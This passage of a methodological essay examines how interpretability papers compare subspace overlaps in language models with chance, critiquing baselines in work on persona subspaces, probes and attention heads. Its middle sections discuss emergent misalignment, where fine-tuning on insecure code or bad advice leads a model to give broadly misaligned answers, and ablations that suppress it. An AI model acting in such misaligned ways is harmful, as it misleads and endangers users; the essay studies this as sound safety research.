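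This is good evidence that training reduces the overlap between the planes, but the comparison with untrained models doesn't show whether the planes end up closer to perpendicular than random ones. Training could have removed whatever made them overlap at first and left them in random orientations. The main model has a width of 120, so two random planes overlap by 2/120, or 0.017, on average, which is hard to tell from zero on a scale from 0 to 1. The ten final overlaps would have to average less than about 0.011 to rule out random orientations at the 5% level, or less than about 0.003 in the 480-dimensional model that Shai and colleagues also trained.

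Comparing the planes with random ones inside the space that the trained model uses is circular. After training, 11 dimensions contained 95% of the variance, and two random planes in 11 dimensions have an average overlap of 0.18, so the trained planes' overlap might appear far below chance. But five random planes in 120 dimensions span only ten dimensions, and their overlap would appear just as far below chance if they were compared with random planes inside that span.

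Shai and colleagues also support orthogonality by counting the dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variance, for each of the five processes separately and for all five together. The separate counts added up to 14 and the joint count was 12, which they describe as "approximate but not exact orthogonality". In their appendix, they say that dimensions add up only if subspaces have no intersection, and they equate this with orthogonality. But subspaces that meet only at the origin need not be orthogonal. For example, two lines at an angle of 1° meet only there, and their dimensions add up to two.

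The 95% threshold makes the count slightly more informative, because two nearly parallel lines can count as one dimension. If two lines at an angle θ have equal variance and vary independently, the larger principal component contains a share (1 + cos θ)/2 of the total variance. This share is below 95% at any angle above about 26°, so the count is two whether the lines are 30° apart or perpendicular.

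The main claim, that the model tracks the processes separately, doesn't depend on orthogonality. Tracking all combinations would have required 135 dimensions for 95% of the variance, but the trained model used 11. A model of width 120 could not represent 135 dimensions, but the model of width 480 also used the smaller representation.

### A reporting checklist

A reader can check a reported overlap against chance if the paper includes the following:

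- the formula for the overlap, both ranks, and the dimension of the space (the width, or the number of examples for canonical correlations);
- how the researchers chose the ranks, and whether the null draws repeated that choice;
- how they drew the null subspaces and what they held fixed;
- the raw overlap, with the mean and the 5th and 95th percentiles of the null draws;
- the p-value, the number of draws and the tail tested;
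- the number of layers, concepts and models they searched, and how they corrected for the search;
- the chance-corrected overlap, if they compare different ranks or widths;
- for a claim of orthogonality, the value of √(mpq/2) for the m pairs tested.

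## What have comparisons with chance shown in language models?

Concept subspaces in language models usually overlap far more than uniformly random subspaces do. Most of the gaps in the table below are too large for random orientation to explain. A shared concept could explain them, but so could the fact that the subspaces come from the same model and the same estimator, and sometimes from similar labels.

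| Comparison | Rank | Width | Summary | Observed | Uniform chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona subspaces in four subject areas | 4 | 5,120 | normalised overlap | 0.513 | 0.0008 |
| Style subspaces in the same areas | 4 | 5,120 | normalised overlap | 0.801 | 0.0008 |
| Topic subspaces in the same areas | 4 | 5,120 | normalised overlap | 0.455 | 0.0008 |
| Persona core and style core | 8 | 5,120 | normalised overlap | 0.182 | 0.0016 |
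| Activation shifts of three fine-tuned models | 1 | 5,120 | cosine | 0.90 | 0.011 |
| Knowledge and prediction probes, early to middle layers | 3 | about 4,000 | mean angle | 60–80° | 88.7° |
| Knowledge and prediction probes, late layers | 3 | about 4,000 | mean angle | near 90° | 88.7° |
| Query weights, untrained GPT-2 small | 64 | 768 | normalised overlap | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Query weights, trained GPT-2 small | 64 | 768 | normalised overlap | 0.188 | 0.083 |
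| Query weights, Llama-3.2-1B | 64 | 2,048 | normalised overlap | 0.100 | 0.031 |

### Personas at 657 times chance

A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can start to behave badly on unrelated questions, which is known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* looks for the source of this behavior in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such fine-tuning. The model first generates a response under a neutral system prompt. It then processes this response twice, once after a system prompt that describes a dangerously reckless writer and once after one that describes a careful writer. Since the response is the same, any difference in its activations comes from the system prompts.

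The paper collects these differences for 12 prompts and 24 layers in each of four areas: medicine, finance, sports and code. The four strongest directions among each area's differences span its persona subspace. The overlap between two areas ranges from 0.479 to 0.545 and averages 0.513, which is 657 times the uniform chance level of 4/5,120, or 0.00078. The overlap of a single random pair has a standard deviation of 0.00028, so the average is more than 1,800 standard deviations above chance.

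This result rules out the possibility that the subspaces are oriented independently and uniformly at random. That was already unlikely, because all four subspaces come from the same layers of one model, and the persona prompts use the same sentence and change only the description of the writer. Any contrast between two system prompts might produce a large overlap under these conditions.

The paper's own controls suggest this. It built style subspaces (formal against casual, for example) and topic subspaces in the same way. The style subspaces overlapped across areas by 0.801, and the topic subspaces by 0.455. If we take the topic value as the chance level, the chance-corrected overlap for personas drops from 0.51 to 0.11. That may be too strict, because the model could really represent a change of topic similarly in all four areas. It could also be too lenient, because the topic differences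 spread over more directions than the persona differences. The top four topic directions are therefore probably less stable, and would overlap less even if the model shared both contrasts equally across areas.

The paper argues against comparing these scores directly, because a casual register looks much the same in medicine and in code. Style would score highly whether or not a persona is a kind of style. This is a good argument, but it also applies to the persona score. A reckless writer may look much the same in medicine and in code, and a ratio of 657 doesn't show whether the model represents that writer as a character or as a collection of words like "harmful" and "dangerous". A more direct test would use descriptions that share no words across the four areas.

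### Only seventy relabellings

The paper also compares the three types using the relabelling test from the section on permuted labels, which randomly reassigns the type labels of the pooled subspaces. The p-value is 0.0017 for personas overlapping more than topics, and 0.9885 for personas overlapping more than styles.

The second p-value is close to 1, which in this one-sided test is evidence for style's lead. Personas did better against style in almost every relabelling than with the real labels, so style's lead is about as extreme as this test can show.

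The first p-value, 0.0017, is too low. There are only 70 ways to divide eight subspaces into two labelled groups of four, and one of them is the real labelling, so an exact p-value can't be lower than 1/70, or 0.014. Sampling error is an unlikely explanation if the test used 10,000 draws, as the paper's permutation tests generally do. About 143 of those draws should reproduce the real labelling and tie with the real result, but a p-value of 0.0017 means that only about 16 were counted as matching or exceeding it. Rounding error might be responsible, if it kept most of the ties from being counted.

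A p-value of 0.014 would still be evidence that persona and topic subspaces aren't interchangeable. But 0.014 is the lowest p-value possible with four areas, however large the difference, and the difference here is only 0.058.

### How much do personas share with style?

For its main argument that personas are distinct from style, the paper uses a different measure. It combines the four subspaces of each type into a "shared core" of rank 8 and computes the overlap between cores. The overlap is 0.182 between persona and style and 0.097 between persona and topic, both below the limit of 0.30 that the paper set in advance. The paper concludes that about 82% of the persona core lies outside the style core.

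We could also divide by chance here, as the paper did for personas in different areas. Chance overlap at rank 8 is 8/5,120, or 0.0016, so the persona core overlaps the style core at 117 times chance. The paper acknowledges that the two aren't orthogonal. But a large ratio isn't enough to show that two subspaces represent the same thing, so this one doesn't show that personas are a kind of style.

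The 82% also depends on the rank of the cores. A normalised overlap of 0.182 at rank 8 is a total overlap of 1.46, and the paper notes that only the first one or two of the eight cosines are appreciable. Persona subspaces from two different areas have a normalised overlap of 0.513 at rank 4, which is a total of 2.05. Persona and style therefore share about one and a half directions, while personas in different areas share about two. The paper's ratio between the normalised overlaps is 2.8, but the ratio between the totals is only 1.4. If the shared directions are among the four strongest in both cores, cores of rank 4 could overlap by as much as 0.36, which would exceed the limit. Repeating the measurement at several ranks would show whether they do.

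The smallest possible p-value is even higher in the relabelling test for the cores. Swapping the labels of two cores doesn't change their overlap, so every value occurs at least twice among the 70 relabellings. The p-value therefore can't be below 2/70, or about 0.029, although the paper reports 0.0149 and 0.0089. The paper treats both as the smallest p-values the test can give and relies instead on its limits for the size of the overlap. That is sensible, but it makes the choice of rank even more important.

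The paper also reports that the shared persona core captures 89% to 94% of each area's subspace, and gives 0.00078 as the chance level. An appendix table describes the same four numbers as the share of variance that each area's subspace retains, so their meaning is unclear. The true chance level for capture is much higher because the core was fitted to these same subspaces. If the four subspaces were perpendicular, they would span 16 directions, and a core containing eight of those directions would capture half of each subspace on average. If the four areas shared exactly two directions and were otherwise perpendicular, the overlap between areas would be 0.5 and the average capture 0.875. A capture of about 0.9 therefore adds little to what we could already infer from the overlap.

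### Does removing a random subspace prove much?

Interventions provide the stronger evidence about personas. After fine-tuning on bad advice, a model gave broadly misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. Removing a rank-4 persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced this to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same rank left it at 27.5%.

The random subspace is a weak control because it contains only 0.08% of an activation's squared length on average, so removing it could hardly have changed anything. The paper notes that it lacks a control carrying as much of the activation as the persona subspace. Removing the persona subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data. The model may have lost the ability to play a bad character, or a more general ability. Removing the style subspace would be a useful control, because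 that subspace comes from the same procedure and probably carries far more of the activation than a random one.

The paper did test one alternative explanation, that removing the persona subspace works by damaging the model's usual assistant persona. The subspace has a cosine of 0.565 with a direction for the assistant persona. Removing a version of the subspace made perpendicular to that direction still reduced misalignment to zero.

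### Random adapters instead of random directions

The paper uses a much better null distribution for a different question. It compares three published models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Each consists of the original model and an adapter, a small set of additional weights. The paper measures how each adapter shifts the activations, removes a component the shifts share, and computes how well the remaining shifts agree, as a cosine between 0 and 1. The cosine is 0.90 and ranges from 0.84 to 0.94 across 24 layers.

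Two uniformly random directions in 5,120 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of √(2/π)/√5,120, or 0.011. The paper gives a slightly higher floor of 0.014, which matches the root mean square, 1/√5,120. Its baseline, however, comes from putting matched random adapters through the same analysis. Their shifts agree at 0.11, ten times the uniform average. Before the paper removes the common component, they agree at 0.16.

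Random weights can produce aligned shifts because the activations they act on vary much more in some directions than in others, and later layers amplify some changes more than others. We can express the size of this effect as an effective dimension, which is the number of dimensions in which uniformly random directions would have the same typical cosine. For a cosine of 0.11, it is only about 50 to 80, depending on whether "typical" means the average or the root mean square.

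The observed 0.90 is about 80 times the uniform average, but only eight times the level for random adapters. The second ratio is still large enough to rule out arbitrary weight changes as an explanation for the agreement. However, random adapters are untrained, while the three real ones all learned from conversations in which a user gets advice. The real adapters may therefore share changes in tone or length that have nothing to do with bad behaviour, and removing the common component may not eliminate those changes. Adapters trained on good advice would be a stricter comparison.

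In another experiment in the same paper, fine-tuning on bad data from four areas raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128 nats (units of natural logarithm), while fine-tuning on the same amount of harmless data from four areas raised it by 115. If we had compared the first model only with the original one, we would have attributed the whole increase to the bad data, even though about 90% of it also occurs with harmless data.

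### Two probes with similar labels

For multiple-choice questions, Park and colleagues compared a probe for the correct answer with a probe for the answer the model picks. They subtracted the average weight vector from each probe, which leaves a subspace of rank 3 when there are four options. Their baseline of 88.7° is the average over 100 pairs of random subspaces built the same way.

In early and middle layers, the mean angle is 60° to 80°, far below this baseline. But there is a simple reason to expect some overlap. The two probes train on the same activations, and whenever the model answers correctly, their labels are identical. If the model picks each option equally often and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options, the correlation between the two sets of labels is

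$$\rho=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\tfrac14}{1-\tfrac14}.$$

The subspaces would still overlap if we shuffled the pairs of labels among the questions, as with the formality and politeness labels earlier. Here the cosines of all three principal angles would be roughly ρ. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gives the following angles.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Label correlation | Angle from shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
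| GSM8k | 32.6% | 0.10 | 84° |
| BBH-Algorithmic | 45.1% | 0.27 | 74° |
| TruthfulQA | 56.7% | 0.42 | 65° |

These angles are estimates, and the details of training could change them. But they cover much of the observed range of 60° to 80°, so similar labels could account for much of the overlap. The uniform baseline can't reveal this because its random subspaces have no labels.

In the late layers, the angle rises to nearly 90°. Park and colleagues interpret this as the model routing the correct answer and its own prediction along distinct directions. The late angles are no evidence for this separation when compared with the uniform baseline, since random subspaces are just as far apart. The shuffled pairs would support the claim better, because if similar labels alone tend to produce angles of 65° to 84°, an angle near 90° requires some explanation.

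Unreliable probe weights are one possible explanation. The TruthfulQA training set has 2,208 examples, fewer than the 4,096 weights for each option, so very different weights can make almost the same predictions. We could check this by training two knowledge probes on separate halves of the questions and measuring the angle between them. If that angle were also close to 90°, we could learn nothing from the late-layer result about how the model separates knowledge from prediction. A small angle would make the argument for separate directions much stronger.

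Park and colleagues also found that the angle is larger on benchmarks where the model disagrees with the knowledge probe more often. Across eight benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.976 for Llama and 0.619 for Qwen 2.5 7B, though the Qwen result was not significant. Accuracy could explain some of this correlation. When a model answers most questions correctly, the two probes' labels are nearly the same, which would tend to reduce both the angle and the disagreement. For Llama, accuracy and disagreement have a rank correlation of about −0.7 across the 11 benchmarks in the main results. Repeating the analysis with shuffled pairs of labels would show how much of the 0.976 correlation remains without any real knowledge in the activations.

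None of this affects their practical result. When they adjusted Llama's activations so that the prediction probe's scores followed the knowledge probe's, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 56.7% to as much as 73.5%. The adjustment works whatever the angle between the subspaces, because the knowledge probe is more accurate than the model.

### Subspaces found by optimisation

Feucht and colleagues searched for subspaces that control Llama-3.1-8B's answers in arithmetic with months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. They trained each subspace separately and kept the rank that worked best, which was 8 for months and weekdays and 16 for hours and ordinary numbers. Subspaces for the same variable in different tasks overlap most in similar layers, which they take as one sign of a shared mechanism.

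Because the subspaces differ in rank, each pair of tasks has its own chance level. In 4,096 dimensions, the mean cosine is 0.038 for two uniformly random subspaces of rank 8 and 0.053 for two of rank 16. It is highest, at 0.058, for one of each, because only eight directions have to be matched and 16 dimensions are available to match them. Without a separate baseline for each pair, months would seem slightly closer to hours than to weekdays even if all these subspaces were random.

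Optimisation can also make subspaces overlap for reasons unrelated to the tasks, and comparing them with random subspaces can't reveal this. If a task needs only five directions and we search for 16, the training hardly constrains the other 11, which may stay close to where the optimiser started. Two runs that start from the same random matrix could then share many directions that neither task uses. To rule this out, we would repeat the search from different starting points. We could also train on shuffled target answers to measure how much overlap the search produces when there is nothing to find.

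The best evidence for a shared mechanism is that activations from one task can be used in another. Feucht and colleagues took activations from addition problems, such as 6 + 8, and inserted them into questions about months, weekdays or hours, within the combined subspace of both tasks. At layer 18, the model converted the sum into the expected month, weekday or hour at least 40% of the time. When they inserted activations from month questions into addition problems, the model output the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high, a side effect they also observed. The insertion doesn't require the two subspaces to overlap by any particular amount, because it replaces everything in both.

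One of their baselines also accounts for the effect of searching many planes for the best match. They identified 28 neurons that carry out the addition, and for each one they searched 149 candidate planes, each representing numbers as points on a circle of a different period. For comparison, they ran the same search for every neuron in that part of the layer and averaged the results. Searching raises the overlap expected by chance. A random direction has a typical cosine of 0.02 with a single plane, but about 0.05 with the best of 149 independent ones. Using real neurons also accounts for any general tendency of that layer to write in certain directions.

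### Attention heads before and after training

Attention heads are a good test case because we know how much they overlap by chance in a real model. Since the heads of an untrained GPT-2 small overlap at the uniform level, the increase that Xiao and colleagues found must come from training, not from the architecture or a mistake in the code. But comparing with an untrained model doesn't show what the heads learned. They may work together, or they may all read from the same few directions because the activations vary most there.

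Yamagiwa and colleagues compare different types of weights in the same model. An attention head reads from the activations through its query, key and value weights and writes back through its output weights, so there are 16 ways to pair the weights of two heads. For each pairing, they measure how far the distribution of total overlaps is from a normal distribution with the mean and variance expected for random subspaces. The difference is largest when the query weights of two heads are paired and smallest when value weights are paired with output weights.

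Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, reflects differences in both mean and spread. The total overlap of random subspaces has a mean of 5.33 and a standard deviation of only 0.11. If the real overlaps had the same mean but five times the spread, their divergence from the random distribution would be about 10 nats. It would also be about 10 nats if the spread stayed the same and the mean rose from 5.33 to 5.83, which would raise the normalised overlap from 0.083 to 0.091. A large divergence is strong evidence that the weights aren't random, but the average overlap may be only slightly higher than chance, or no higher at all.

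Yamagiwa and colleagues warn against using this distribution as the null in a significance test, because even the pairing closest to it has a visibly different spread. They recommend a baseline derived from the observed weights. The closest pairing might be a good baseline. If it compares what an earlier head reads with what a later head writes, no information flows directly from the later head to the earlier one, and much of their overlap would come from general properties of the trained model. It wouldn't be a perfect null, because a later head could learn to overwrite what an earlier one read.

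They also tested the overlap without random subspaces, by ranking pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 small by overlap and checking whether heads with a known role came first. Of the model's 144 heads, 36 have a known role in a task where the model works out who receives an object in a sentence. The overlap measure scored 0.395 on average, compared with 0.265 for an older score based on the size of the weights and about 0.25 for a random order. All the subspaces have the same rank and width, so the overlap expected by chance is the same for every pair.

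Heads with the same role also tended to overlap more than other pairs. The probability that a same-role pair overlapped more than another pair was 0.81, where chance is 0.5. Some of this may be due to position, since heads with the same role are often in nearby layers. For example, the heads that copy names to the output are mostly in the late layers, where their weights may be similar for other reasons. Comparing each same-role pair only with pairs of unrelated heads from the same two layers would remove this effect.
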